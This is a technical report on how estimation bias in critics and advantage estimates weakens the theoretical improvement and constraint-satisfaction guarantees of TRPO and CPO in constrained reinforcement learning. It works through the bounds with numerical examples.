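# How estimation bias erodes theoretical safety guarantees in policy optimization

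## Background: policies, value estimates and constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers use it to train robots, game-playing programs and language models. Some of its algorithms come with theorems guaranteeing that each update will not reduce the program's expected performance, or will keep the expected amount of some harm close to a set limit. These theorems assume exact values for certain quantities, above all the total reward or harm that follows from each possible action. In practice these values are unknown, so a neural network estimates them from limited experience, and its estimates are often wrong in a consistent direction. This report examines how much of the guarantee still holds when that happens.

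### Policies, returns and advantages

The usual mathematical setting is the Markov decision process. At each time step the learner is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on s and a. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, and an update changes its parameters.

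The return J(π) is the expected total reward from following π from the start. Most of the theory discounts later rewards, so J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where E is the average over chance events and the discount factor γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The value V(s) is the same discounted total counted from state s onward. The action value Q(s,a) is the total if the learner first takes action a and then follows π. Their difference is the advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in that state. Since V is the average of Q over the policy's choices, the advantages in any state average to zero under that policy.

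### Costs and the constrained problem

Safety requirements are often hard to express in a reward. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) give the example of a factory robot arm that could damage itself or hurt people nearby while it learns. They argue for a separate signal, so that the learner receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. In their experiments with simulated robots, the cost was 1 for each step in an unsafe state.

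The expected total cost J_C(π) has the same formula as the return, with cost in place of reward. The same substitution gives the cost value V_C, the cost action value Q_C and the cost advantage A_C, in the notation of *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026). A positive cost advantage means that an action has a higher expected total cost than the policy's average.

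For example, a car at a crossing can brake, with an expected future cost of 1, or drive on, with an expected future cost of 5. A policy that brakes nine times in ten has V_C = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 in this state, so the cost advantage is −0.4 for braking and +3.6 for driving on. If a new policy brakes only eight times in ten here, and the old policy takes over afterwards, the expected cost rises by 0.8 × (−0.4) + 0.2 × 3.6 = 0.4, to 1.8.

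The constrained problem is to maximize J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d, where d is the cost limit. There may be several costs, each with its own limit. This setting is called a constrained Markov decision process, and Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace it to a 1999 book by Eitan Altman. The best permitted policy may have to choose between actions at random. If the limit at the crossing were 2, always braking would leave part of the allowance unused and always driving on would exceed the limit, but driving on a quarter of the time would meet the limit exactly.

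A limit on an expected total is a fairly weak notion of safety. A policy with a total of 0 in 99 episodes and 200 in the hundredth satisfies an average limit of 2. Kushwaha and colleagues distinguish this limit from stricter ones, such as a cap that must hold at every step (for example, a torque limit, where one excess can ruin a motor) or a cap on the probability of ever failing. They note that research mostly uses the expected total because its theory is well developed.

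Discounting adds a further mismatch. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, observe that many benchmark tasks limit the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode, while the usual formulation limits the discounted sum. Over 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, for example, 25 unsafe steps at the start add about 22 to the discounted cost, while 25 at the end add about 0.001.

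### The training loop

Many algorithms with guarantees of this kind build on trust region policy optimization (TRPO), which Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*. A common form combines the policy with a critic, a second network that predicts the policy's future reward from each state. In each round of training, the current policy acts in a simulator while the program records states, actions and rewards. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, recorded 50,000 time steps per round for a two-legged robot. From the rewards and the critic's predictions, the program computes an estimated advantage for each recorded action. It then searches the trust region, the set of policies close enough to the current one, for a policy that gives more probability to the actions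 with high estimated advantages. It refits the critic to the recorded data only after updating the policy, because a critic that already fitted the data perfectly would make every estimated advantage zero.

Finding a candidate policy's true return requires running the policy, so the search maximizes a surrogate instead. The surrogate is the average estimated advantage of the candidate's actions over the states that the old policy visited.

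Constrained versions also need cost estimates, typically made with the help of a cost critic. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm of Achiam and colleagues, adds the cost change predicted by the candidate's cost advantages to the estimated total cost of the current policy, and requires the sum to be at most d. If no candidate within reach meets this requirement, CPO takes a recovery step that only lowers the cost. An error in the estimated total for the current policy is a level error, and an error in the estimated advantage of an action is an advantage error. For example, if a cost critic overestimates both actions at the crossing by 2, the level is wrong but the advantages are still correct, because the difference between the actions is unchanged.

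Lagrangian methods instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward, and raise the weight for as long as the cost exceeds the limit. As Achiam and colleagues point out, this guarantees at most that the final policy meets the limit, not that the policies during training do. In their test with a four-legged robot, a Lagrangian method kept roughly to the limit until the robot learned to run, around iteration 350, and then the cost rose sharply.

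### Measuring the size of a step

Deciding whether two policies are "close enough" requires a measure of the distance between them, and researchers use two. Suppose the old policy brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1, and the new policy changes these probabilities to 0.8 and 0.2.

Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two policies' action probabilities, here ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. This means one can run the policies side by side, using shared random numbers, so that they choose different actions only one time in ten.

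The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. From old to new it is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.8) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.037. In the opposite direction it is about 0.044, so KL is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is also more sensitive than total variation to changes in the probability of rare actions. Changing the probabilities from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.89 and 0.11 again gives a total variation of 0.1, but the KL divergence from old to new is 0.081, because the rare action has become eleven times as likely. A small KL divergence implies a small total variation, so a proof in terms of total variation can support an algorithm that limits KL divergence.

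In their robot experiments, Schulman and colleagues set the TRPO limit at a KL divergence of 0.01. At the crossing, this limit would let the probability of braking fall from 0.9 to about 0.85. But the practical algorithm limits the average KL divergence over states, so the policy may change much more in a state that rarely appears in the data.

### Four sources of error

In practice, an update can go wrong in several ways that are often all called "error". These have different remedies, and a guarantee can hold under one kind of error but fail under another.

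Estimation bias is the part of an estimate's error that does not average out with more data. *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling* (2025) defines a critic's bias as the difference between its average estimate of an action value and the true value. *Start Classifying* (2026), a study of critics for language-model training, compared a critic's predictions for partly written answers with reference values from 256 fresh continuations. The critic, trained in the standard way on squared error, overestimated the value of answers that were likely to fail and underestimated the value of those likely to succeed.

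A critic can fit its training data well and still be biased. In *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026), a critic came to match its training targets almost perfectly while policy training stayed unstable. The targets were built partly from the critic's own predictions, which made them both biased and easy to match. At the crossing, a cost critic that estimated the cost of driving on as 1 instead of 5 would give both actions a cost advantage of zero. Doubling the probability of driving on would then seem to leave the expected cost unchanged, though it adds 0.4.

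Sampling variance is the variation in estimates from one finite batch of data to the next, for example because one batch happens to contain more accidents. Four times as much independent data roughly halves the typical error. Algorithms use critics to reduce this variance, since a critic's predictions are steadier than raw outcomes, but critics introduce bias. Schulman and colleagues, in the paper on generalized advantage estimation, call bias "more pernicious" than variance because even with unlimited samples it can stop an algorithm from converging or lead it to a poor solution.

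Another source of error is distribution shift, the difference between the states that the old policy visits and those that the new one will visit. A car that drives on more often will be in the middle of a junction more often, and the old data contain few such moments. The surrogate does not account for this shift, so it can be inaccurate even when every advantage is exact. *Safe Policy Iteration* explains the reasoning behind cautious updates. Similar policies visit similar states, and when two policies do so, the action values of one predict the performance of the other well.

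Lim and Yoo describe a less obvious case, in which earlier policies can still affect data that the current policy has just produced. When thousands of simulators run in parallel, each contributes only a short stretch of an episode per round, and many stretches begin in states that earlier policies reached.

Optimization approximations simplify the search for the next policy, because an exact search takes too much computation for a large network. CPO therefore replaces the surrogate and the cost constraint with linear approximations around the current parameters, and the KL limit with a quadratic one. CPO then checks the resulting step and, if it violates the constraint, shortens it until the constraint holds. This check uses the same estimates as the step, so it can detect errors from the linearization but not errors in the cost estimates.

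More data reduces variance, and smaller steps reduce both distribution shift and linearization error, but neither reduces bias much. If the estimated advantages favor the wrong actions, even a small step makes the policy more likely to choose them.

### The two promises

Monotonic improvement is the guarantee that J never falls from one policy to the next. In the TRPO paper, Schulman and colleagues prove it for an idealized algorithm that computes every advantage exactly and penalizes moving away from the old policy. When they list how the practical algorithm differs from this one, they write that "our theory ignores estimation error for the advantage function". *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026) uses the result as a starting point for training language-model agents.

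The second guarantee is that every policy during training nearly satisfies the constraints. Achiam and colleagues first derive an update that, with exact values, keeps the cost within the limit and never lowers the return, but its steps would be too small to be useful. CPO takes larger steps and has a weaker guarantee. The cost may exceed the limit d, and the return may fall, by amounts that depend on the size of the trust region.

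Papers differ on how accurate the value estimates must be. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, showed that always taking the action with the highest estimated value does not guarantee improvement and only limits how much worse the policy can get. Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Critics*, go further and write that the guarantees of cautious methods such as TRPO require accurate values for every state and action, which no realistic system has. That requirement is probably too strict. Kakade and Langford's scheme moves only part of the way toward a new policy, and it needs that policy's actions to be better on average over the visited states, not in each one. Users of the scheme must still establish that this average gain is positive, and a biased critic can get its sign wrong.

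## What the theorems guarantee when values are exact

Kakade and Langford's condition, that the new actions be better on average over the visited states, comes from an exact formula for the difference between two policies' returns. TRPO and CPO build on the same formula. This section derives the bounds on a single update from this formula, assuming every value and advantage is exact.

### The performance difference identity

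Let π be the current policy and π′ a candidate to replace it. Then

J(π′) − J(π) = 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a)], with states s from d′ and actions a from π′.

Here A is the advantage under the old policy, and d′ is the discounted state distribution of the new policy π′, the share of time π′ spends in each state when later steps count for less. In symbols, d′(s) = (1−γ) · (P₀(s) + γP₁(s) + γ²P₂(s) + …), where Pₜ(s) is the probability that π′ is in state s at step t.

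Kakade and Langford's proof takes a few lines. The advantage of an action is the average of r + γV(next state) − V(current state), where V is the old policy's value. They sum these terms along an episode of the new policy, with the usual discounting. The value of every state after the first is added once as the next state and subtracted once as the current state, so it cancels. This leaves the discounted reward of the episode minus the value of its first state. The average discounted reward is J(π′), and the average value of the first state is J(π).

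The identity has no error term, however different the two policies are, and it holds for costs as well as rewards. If the new policy's average advantage is zero or more in every state, its return cannot be lower. But Schulman and colleagues point out that when values are estimated, the average advantage will typically be negative in some states. The change in return then depends on how often the new policy visits those states, and its state distribution, d′, is unknown until someone runs the policy.

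### The error from using the old policy's states

The surrogate avoids this problem by using the old policy's state distribution, d, in place of d′. Suppose a car meets two crossings in a row and incurs a cost of 100 only if it drives on at both. The old policy drives on with probability 0.1 at each crossing, and the new one with probability 0.2. Ignoring discounting, the expected cost rises from 0.01 × 100 = 1 to 0.04 × 100 = 4.

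At the first crossing, the cost advantage is 9 for driving on and −1 for braking, so the new policy's average is 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 1 = 1. If the car drove on there, the cost advantages at the second crossing are 90 and −10, and the average is 10. If it braked, its action at the second crossing doesn't affect the cost. The old policy reaches the dangerous state one time in ten, so the surrogate adds 0.1 × 10 = 1 and predicts a total cost of 3. The new policy reaches it two times in ten, so the identity adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 and gives the correct total of 4.

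The surrogate accounts correctly for each change on its own but misses the effect of changing both decisions at once, which is 0.1 × 0.1 × 100 = 1. In general, the predicted gain grows in proportion to the size of the change and the error grows with its square, so a small enough step in a good direction always helps. The theorems differ mainly in how they calculate what step is small enough.

Kakade and Langford did so for mixtures, in which the new policy follows the old one with probability 1−α and some other policy with probability α. They proved that

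J(new) − J(old) ≥ α/(1−γ) · (Ā − 2αγε/(1−γ(1−α))),

where Ā is the other policy's average advantage over the old policy's states, and ε is the size of its largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any one state. They then chose a step with a guaranteed gain. With values rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, α = (1−γ)Ā/4 raises the return by at least Ā²/8. For γ = 0.99 and Ā = 0.1, the new policy would take one decision in 4,000 from the other policy, for a guaranteed gain of 0.00125.

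### The TRPO bound

Mixtures are unwieldy when the policies are neural networks. Schulman and colleagues therefore extended the result to any two policies:

J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − 4γεα²/(1−γ)².

L(π′) is the old return plus the gain the surrogate predicts. Here α is the largest total variation distance between the two policies in any state, and ε is the largest absolute advantage of any action in any state.

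The proof runs the two policies side by side with shared random numbers, so that in each state they choose the same action with probability at least 1−α. The probability that they have not disagreed after t steps is therefore at least (1−α)ᵗ. Until they first disagree, they are in the same state and the surrogate is exact. After that, they may be in different states. The new policy's average advantage is at most 2αε in any state, so the resulting error at step t is at most 4αε(1 − (1−α)ᵗ). Adding up these errors with discounting gives the penalty in the formula. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from how long the policies have had to diverge, and the other comes from how long the error then accumulates.

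The square of the total variation is never larger than the KL divergence, so the bound also holds with a penalty of C times the largest KL divergence over all states, where C = 4γε/(1−γ)². The idealized algorithm picks the policy that maximizes L minus this penalty. For the old policy π, the penalty is zero and L minus the penalty equals J(π), so the maximum is at least J(π). The bound guarantees that the new policy's true return is at least this maximum, so the return never falls from one round to the next.

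All of this assumes exact advantages. Schulman and colleagues note that Kakade and Langford allowed for estimation error. They say the same arguments would work in their own setting, but they omit those arguments for simplicity.

### The bounds behind CPO

TRPO's theorem limits the change in every state, but the practical algorithm limits only the average change. Achiam and colleagues proved a bound that needs only the average. Their Corollary 1 is

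J(π′) − J(π) ≥ 1/(1−γ) · E[A(s,a) − (2γε′/(1−γ)) · TV(s)],

with states from the old policy and actions from the new one. TV(s) is the total variation in state s, and ε′ is the size of the new policy's largest average advantage in any state. Corollary 2 is the counterpart for costs, an upper bound:

J_C(π′) − J_C(π) ≤ 1/(1−γ) · E[A_C(s,a) + (2γε_C/(1−γ)) · TV(s)],

where ε_C is the same maximum for the cost advantage. Both follow from a more general theorem in which any function of the state can take the place of the value function.

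The surrogate's error is a sum over states of the difference between d′ and d, multiplied by the new policy's average advantage there, so it cannot exceed the total difference between the distributions multiplied by ε′. Achiam and colleagues show that this total difference is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation, because the effects of one changed action can last for about 1/(1−γ) steps. The resulting penalty includes both the average total variation and ε′, which also shrinks as the new policy approaches the old one because the old policy's average advantage is zero in every state. The penalty therefore shrinks with the square of the change in policy, as TRPO's does.

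Pinsker's inequality connects these results to the KL divergence because it implies that the average total variation is at most the square root of half the average KL divergence.

### The guaranteed update and the one in use

The corollaries lead to the fully guaranteed update that Achiam and colleagues derived before CPO. This update lowers the predicted return by a multiple of the square root of the KL divergence, and adds another multiple of that square root to the predicted cost before comparing the cost with the limit d. If the first policy met the limit, a solution always exists, because the old policy satisfies the constraint.

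These penalties are very steep when γ is close to 1. In TRPO, the surrogate can predict a gain of at most 2αε/(1−γ), and the idealized algorithm never accepts a penalty larger than the predicted gain. Together with Pinsker's inequality, these limits keep the KL divergence between the old and new policies to at most (1−γ)²/(8γ²) in any state. For γ = 0.99, this is about 0.000013, whatever the task. A policy that brakes at a crossing with probability 0.9 could lower that probability only to about 0.8985 in one round.

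TRPO and CPO therefore drop the penalty and instead limit the average KL divergence to a fixed δ. The usual limit, δ = 0.01, is almost 800 times as large as the largest step of the penalized update. Schulman and colleagues also tested a method with a fixed penalty coefficient, choosing the step size that gave the best final result. It did well on the two easier tasks but, unlike TRPO, did not learn to hop or walk forward.

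For these larger steps, Proposition 1 of Achiam and colleagues limits the loss of return in one update:

J(new) − J(old) ≥ −√(2δ) · γε′/(1−γ)².

The proof is short. The old policy lies in its own trust region and has a surrogate gain of zero, so the policy that the search selects has a gain of zero or more. That leaves only the penalty term from Corollary 1, which the KL limit bounds. Proposition 2 applies the same argument to the cost:

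J_C(new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γε_C/(1−γ)².

### The worst case in numbers

With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the square root of 2δ is 0.141, and the excess in Proposition 2 is about 1,400 times ε_C. If ε_C is 0.1, the new policy may exceed its cost limit by up to about 140.

If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, as in the experiments of Achiam and colleagues, a policy that is unsafe at every step forever has a discounted cost of 1/(1−γ) = 100. The bound allows more than this, so it is vacuous, meaning that it rules out no policy. An ε_C of 0.1 is also modest. In the single-crossing example of the previous section, the cost advantage is 3.6 for driving on and −0.4 for braking, so lowering the probability of braking from 0.9 to 0.85 gives an average cost advantage of 0.2. A KL limit of 0.01 allows roughly this change, and with ε_C at 0.2 the permitted excess is 280.

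The table assumes δ = 0.01 and a cost of at most 1 per step. Its last column gives the value of ε_C above which Proposition 2 is vacuous even for a cost limit of zero. This threshold depends strongly on the discount factor.

| γ | Permitted excess | Highest possible cost | Vacuous if ε_C exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13 × ε_C | 10 | 0.79 |
| 0.99 | 1,400 × ε_C | 100 | 0.071 |
| 0.995 | 5,600 × ε_C | 200 | 0.036 |
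| 0.999 | 141,000 × ε_C | 1,000 | 0.007 |

Achiam and colleagues used γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, with cost limits between 0.1 and 10. In their smallest task, a point-shaped robot collects apples among eight bombs for 15 steps, and each bomb adds 1 to the cost. The total cost cannot exceed 8, so the bound is informative only if ε_C is below about 0.0014.

A user cannot easily check which case applies, because ε_C is a maximum over all states, including those missing from the data. According to *Align and Filter* (2026), the corresponding maximum for rewards is hard to evaluate, which makes the lower bound hard to optimize exactly. The limit on the average KL divergence does not help, because switching from mostly braking to always driving on in a rarely visited state would barely change the average but would raise ε_C to 3.6.

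Schulman and colleagues compared a limit on the average divergence with a limit on the maximum, but only for balancing a pole on a cart, the one task where the maximum was practical to compute. Learning was somewhat slower with the limit on the maximum. They concluded that the two limits have a similar effect, but this one comparison is weak evidence for larger tasks with rare and dangerous states.

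### Discount factors close to 1

Part of the looseness comes from the proof. Dai and Gluzman (2021), in *Refined Policy Improvement Bounds for MDPs*, observe that the lower bounds of TRPO and CPO fall to minus infinity as γ approaches 1. But the quantity these bounds apply to, the difference in return rescaled by 1−γ, approaches a finite difference in average reward per step. *On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning for the Average-Reward Criterion* (2021) also proves that the bounds fail in this way. Yet the algorithms perform best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995, which Dai and Gluzman describe as "a region that the existing bounds do not justify".

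Their own bound replaces one factor of 1/(1−γ) with an ergodicity coefficient, which is small when the starting state has little effect on the process after a few steps. The older proofs in effect assume that a changed action may alter everything that follows, but in many tasks its influence fades, as when a robot regains its balance. Suppose that, from any state, the process has at least a 50% chance of having effectively restarted after five steps. By one of Dai and Gluzman's formulas, the coefficient is then at most about 21 for γ = 0.99, compared with 100 for the factor it replaces. The same reasoning applied to Proposition 2 would reduce the excess from 140 to about 29 when ε_C is 0.1.

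With this improvement, the bound would no longer be vacuous. But the coefficient is a property of the new policy, which nobody has run yet, and a dangerous policy may be one whose mistakes have lasting effects. The refined bound also still contains the maximum over states and assumes exact advantages.

### From the proposition to the program

The CPO program replaces every quantity in Proposition 2 with an estimate. It estimates the current total cost J_C from a batch of 50,000 or 100,000 recorded steps. Achiam and colleagues estimate the reward and cost advantages with generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which blends observed outcomes with a critic's predictions. When the parameter λ is 1, the estimate relies on the observed outcomes, and lower values give more weight to the critic.

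With the linear and quadratic approximations described earlier, CPO can solve a problem with a single constraint in closed form, but approximation errors can push the policy so far over the limit that CPO has to take a recovery step. Proposition 2 does not cover this step, since it assumes that the update met the estimated limit. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tangri and Calliess, 2026) adapts CPO to limit the probability of a high total cost and proves a bound for the same kind of recovery step. Under this bound, the cost may rise by up to the same margin as in Proposition 2, so a recovery step is not guaranteed to lower the cost even with exact advantages.

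Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety factor because of these approximations. In most of their tasks, they added to the cost a learned estimate of how likely the agent was to enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps. This generally kept the true cost closer to its limit, though the margin itself comes from a trained network.

For the four-legged robot and the humanoid, the λ used to estimate cost advantages had to be below 1. Otherwise the program greatly overestimated the slope of the cost and took unsafe steps. The experiments used 0.5, though 0.92 worked nearly as well. Lowering λ reduces noise but increases the bias from the critic. The propositions don't include λ because they don't involve estimates.

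### How much guarantee there was to lose

Later papers describe CPO's guarantee in different ways. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) states that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction in the limit of infinite samples, but that in practice it oscillates around the cost limit and overshoots, partly because its cost advantages are noisy. The first claim is too strong, since Proposition 2 allows the cost to exceed its limit even when every estimate is exact. *ProSh* (2025) is stricter and fits the mathematics better. It states that trust-region methods bound violations near the current policy but do not formally guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

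Milosevic and colleagues get a stronger theoretical guarantee by adding a term to the KL divergence that grows without bound as a policy's expected cost approaches the cost limit. Every policy in the resulting trust region is safe, so exact updates from a safe starting policy would never violate the constraint. But the new term depends on the current policy's expected cost, which has to be estimated, and on the candidate policy's expected cost, which is unavailable during the update. Their practical algorithm therefore uses a surrogate for the term, along with a recovery step much like CPO's.

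Tangri and Calliess, who extend CPO's bounds in a paper dated September 2026, still assume exact values. They write that, "as in the CPO paper, our bounds omit accounting for any error" from estimating advantages or expected costs. They also note that their bound loosens as the discount factor for costs approaches 1 unless the trust region shrinks. Their experiments use undiscounted costs, which means a discount factor of 1, where the formula would divide by zero.

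So the penalized update has a full guarantee when values are exact, but its steps are too small for practical use. The trust-region update's numerical guarantee was often vacuous at ordinary settings even without estimation error, so its good results need another explanation. For example, CPO held the cost almost exactly at its limit in the two tasks with the point-shaped robot, although the guarantee allowed an excess of thousands of times ε_C.

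The likelier explanation is a weaker property that all of these proofs share. With exact advantages, the surrogate for the return has the same slope as the true return at the current policy, and the surrogate for the cost has the same slope as the true cost. A sufficiently small step that improves the return surrogate therefore improves the true return. This property doesn't establish how large a step is safe, but it ensures that the direction is right, which biased advantages can prevent.

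## How bias enters the advantage and cost estimates

As the crossing examples showed, some errors in a cost critic don't change how actions compare, but others make a dangerous action look safe. How much each kind of error affects the policy depends on the formula for the advantage estimate.

### Generalized advantage estimation

GAE starts from the one-step error

δ_t = r_t + γV̂(s_{t+1}) − V̂(s_t),

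where V̂ is the critic's prediction. Suppose the critic predicts 10, the reward is 1 and the prediction for the next state is 12. With γ = 0.99, δ is then 1 + 11.88 − 10 = 2.88, so the step went better than predicted. If the critic were exact, the average of δ_t over the possible next states would equal the advantage of the action.

In their paper on GAE, Schulman and colleagues add up the one-step errors along the recorded path, with weights that shrink by a factor γλ at each step:

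Â_t = δ_t + γλδ_{t+1} + (γλ)²δ_{t+2} + …

With λ = 0, only δ_t remains, so everything after the first reward comes from the critic. With λ = 1, the predictions for all later states cancel, which leaves the observed discounted return minus V̂(s_t). *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses the same sum for costs, with a cost critic.

### From critic error to advantage error

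Let e(s) = V̂(s) − V(s) be the critic's error in state s. Each δ is then the value it would have with an exact critic plus an error, γe(next state) − e(current state). With an exact critic, δ would average to A(s,a) at the first step. It would average to zero at every later step, because the policy chooses those actions and its advantages average to zero over its own actions.

In the error parts, each later state appears twice. The state l+1 steps ahead has weight γ(γλ)^l as a next state and −(γλ)^{l+1} as a current state, and these add up to γ(1−λ)(γλ)^l. The expected estimate is therefore

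E[Â | s,a] = A(s,a) − e(s) + γ(1−λ) · Σ (γλ)^l · E[e(s_{l+1}) | s,a],

where l runs from 0 and s_{l+1} is the state l+1 steps after s.

The term −e(s) is the same for every action in the state, so it does not change how the actions rank. It shifts the surrogate of every candidate policy by the same amount, because each candidate's action probabilities sum to 1. In CPO's cost constraint, this shift could make every candidate's estimated cost too low or too high, but the linear approximation uses only the slope of the cost surrogate, which the shift does not affect.

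The sum at the end is the carry-over from the critic's errors in later states. Different actions lead to different states, so the carry-over can favor one action over another. If the critic's error is a constant c, however, the carry-over is the same for every action, and the carry-over and offset together change each estimate by −c(1−γ)/(1−γλ). For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, a cost critic that is 10 too high everywhere lowers every cost advantage by about 1.7 and doesn't change how the actions compare. The same critic would cause a level error of 10 in a program that took the current policy's total cost from the critic's prediction for the starting state, but CPO computes that total from recorded costs.

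If the critic's error is at most ε in absolute value, the carry-over is at most εγ(1−λ)/(1−γλ). The factor multiplying ε is the total weight that GAE gives to predictions for later states, and Yang and colleagues use the same expression as a discount factor in their bounds. The carry-over can be positive for one action and negative for another, so the estimated difference between two actions can be wrong by up to twice this bound.

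The table shows the carry-over for γ = 0.99 when the critic is wrong by 1 in the states that follow an action.

| λ | Error in the next state only | Error in the next 10 states | Error in all later states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So λ = 0.95 removes most of an error confined to one state but little of one that persists across later states. At the crossing from the first section, the true cost advantages were 3.6 for driving on and −0.4 for braking. Suppose the cost critic underestimates the state just after driving on by 4 and is otherwise exact. With λ = 0, the estimated cost advantage of driving on would be about −0.4, the same as braking. With λ = 0.95, it would be 3.4. But if the critic also underestimated all later states by 4, the estimate would fall to about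 0.3 even with λ = 0.95.

The CPO experiments used λ = 0.5 for cost advantages, although 0.92 worked nearly as well. With their discount factor of 0.995, lowering λ from 0.92 to 0.5 raises the carry-over of a persistent error only from 0.94 to 0.99, but it raises the carry-over of an error in a single state from 0.08 to 0.50.

### Estimators with the right average slope

Schulman and colleagues call an advantage estimator γ-just if putting it in place of the true discounted advantage leaves the expected policy gradient unchanged. The policy gradient is the slope of the return with respect to the policy's parameters θ. In symbols, the condition is

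E[Â_t ∇log π(a_t|s_t)] = E[A(s_t,a_t) ∇log π(a_t|s_t)],

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to θ.

An estimator is provably γ-just if it has the form Q_t − b_t, where Q_t is an unbiased estimate of the discounted action value and b_t depends only on the current state and what came before it. Because action probabilities always sum to 1, any b_t fixed before the action multiplies a quantity whose average is zero.

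A γ-just estimator gives an unbiased estimate of the discounted policy gradient, but it can still be wrong about individual advantages. GAE with λ = 1 is γ-just however inaccurate the critic is, because the critic contributes only an offset that doesn't depend on the action. With λ = 0, GAE is γ-just if the critic is exact, and otherwise it generally biases the gradient.

The name refers to γ because bias is measured against the discounted advantage. But Schulman and colleagues want to maximize the undiscounted total reward, and they treat γ as a way to reduce noise. They point out that, relative to this undiscounted objective, a γ below 1 biases the gradient even with a perfect critic, while a λ below 1 does so only when the critic is wrong. Discounting largely removes from the estimate any effects that take much longer than 1/(1−γ) steps to appear, or about 100 steps for γ = 0.99. This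 error is small if the effect of an action fades sooner.

"High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation" reports that the best values of λ were lower than the best values of γ, and suggests that λ adds far less bias than γ when the critic is reasonably accurate. For a two-legged robot, the best values were between 0.99 and 0.995 for γ and between 0.96 and 0.99 for λ. Setting λ = 0 introduced too much bias to work well, but λ = 1 was not best for this robot either, since its estimates contain all the noise of the observed rewards. Practitioners can always use an unbiased gradient, but they usually accept some bias in order to learn from less data.

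### Why critics are wrong

Some critic error comes from the training targets. *Partial Advantage Estimator for Proximal Policy Optimization* (Song, Jin and colleagues, 2023) works out the simplest case, where the target is one observed reward plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next state. On average, this target is wrong by γ times the expected error in that prediction, so with γ = 0.99, 99% of the error passes back to the current state's target.

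Full observed returns give the critic unbiased targets, so *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) recommends them for reasoning tasks. The critic's value estimates can still be biased, because the network may fit some states badly. Schulman and colleagues also tried targets that blend returns with predictions and noticed no difference in performance.

Bias also arises because the critic always learns from an earlier policy than the one it evaluates, so even a perfect fit leaves an error equal to the old policy's value minus the new one's. If the expected cost is rising from round to round, the cost critic will underestimate it. *On the Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Method for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) links more critic updates between policy updates to less bias.

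The lag can be much longer in language-model training, where many systems are asynchronous and keep generating answers with older copies of the model instead of waiting for each update. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that a critic fitted to an older policy's answers converges to that policy's values. In the paper's measurements, the gap between those values and the current policy's was largest near the start of an answer. Programs often subtract the batch average from the advantages, but this removes only the average gap and leaves its variation between prompts and positions.

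Zhao and colleagues illustrate the problem with λ = 1, where the critic's gap is only an offset and cannot change how actions compare. The observed rewards are a more serious problem here because the old policy wrote the rest of each answer, so they measure how good an action is when the old policy continues from there. On average, the estimate equals the old policy's advantage, which may rank the actions differently. When λ is below 1, the critic's gap also adds a carry-over.

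The offset may still matter in their experiments, which use proximal policy optimization (PPO), a relative of TRPO. PPO limits each update by clipping the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The clipping works differently for positive and negative advantages, so an offset that changes the sign of an advantage also changes the update.

One remedy reweights the first k tokens after each position by how much more or less likely the new policy is to choose them than the old policy, then uses the observed reward without further reweighting. A larger k removes more bias but adds noise. Other methods have no critic and instead compare several answers to the same prompt, which introduces other biases.

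Outdated data can also cause a level error. If the recorded costs come from an older policy, their average estimates that policy's total cost rather than the current policy's, even if the program doesn't use a critic.

### Cut-off episodes

Programs often record a fixed number of steps and stop mid-episode. *On the Second-Order Convergence of Biased Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2023) therefore separates policy gradient bias into a part from the shortened horizon and a part from the critic. If the program ignores the rewards after the cutoff, even an exact critic for the recorded states does not restore them.

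The usual solution, called bootstrapping, is to add the critic's prediction for the last state. With n steps left before the cut, GAE gives that prediction a weight of γ(γλ)^{n−1}. For γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weight is about 0.05 with 50 steps left and 0.99 with one step left. The final action in each segment therefore gets a one-step estimate for any λ.

As a result, λ = 1 no longer removes the critic's bias. In a segment of 16 steps, the estimate for the first action still includes 85% of the critic's error in the last state. This matters in the massively parallel training that Lim and Yoo describe, which uses short segments.

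Song and colleagues discard the estimates near the end of each segment and keep the remaining steps for the next round. In simulated robot tasks, this method outperformed ordinary PPO, though they ran only three random seeds per setting.

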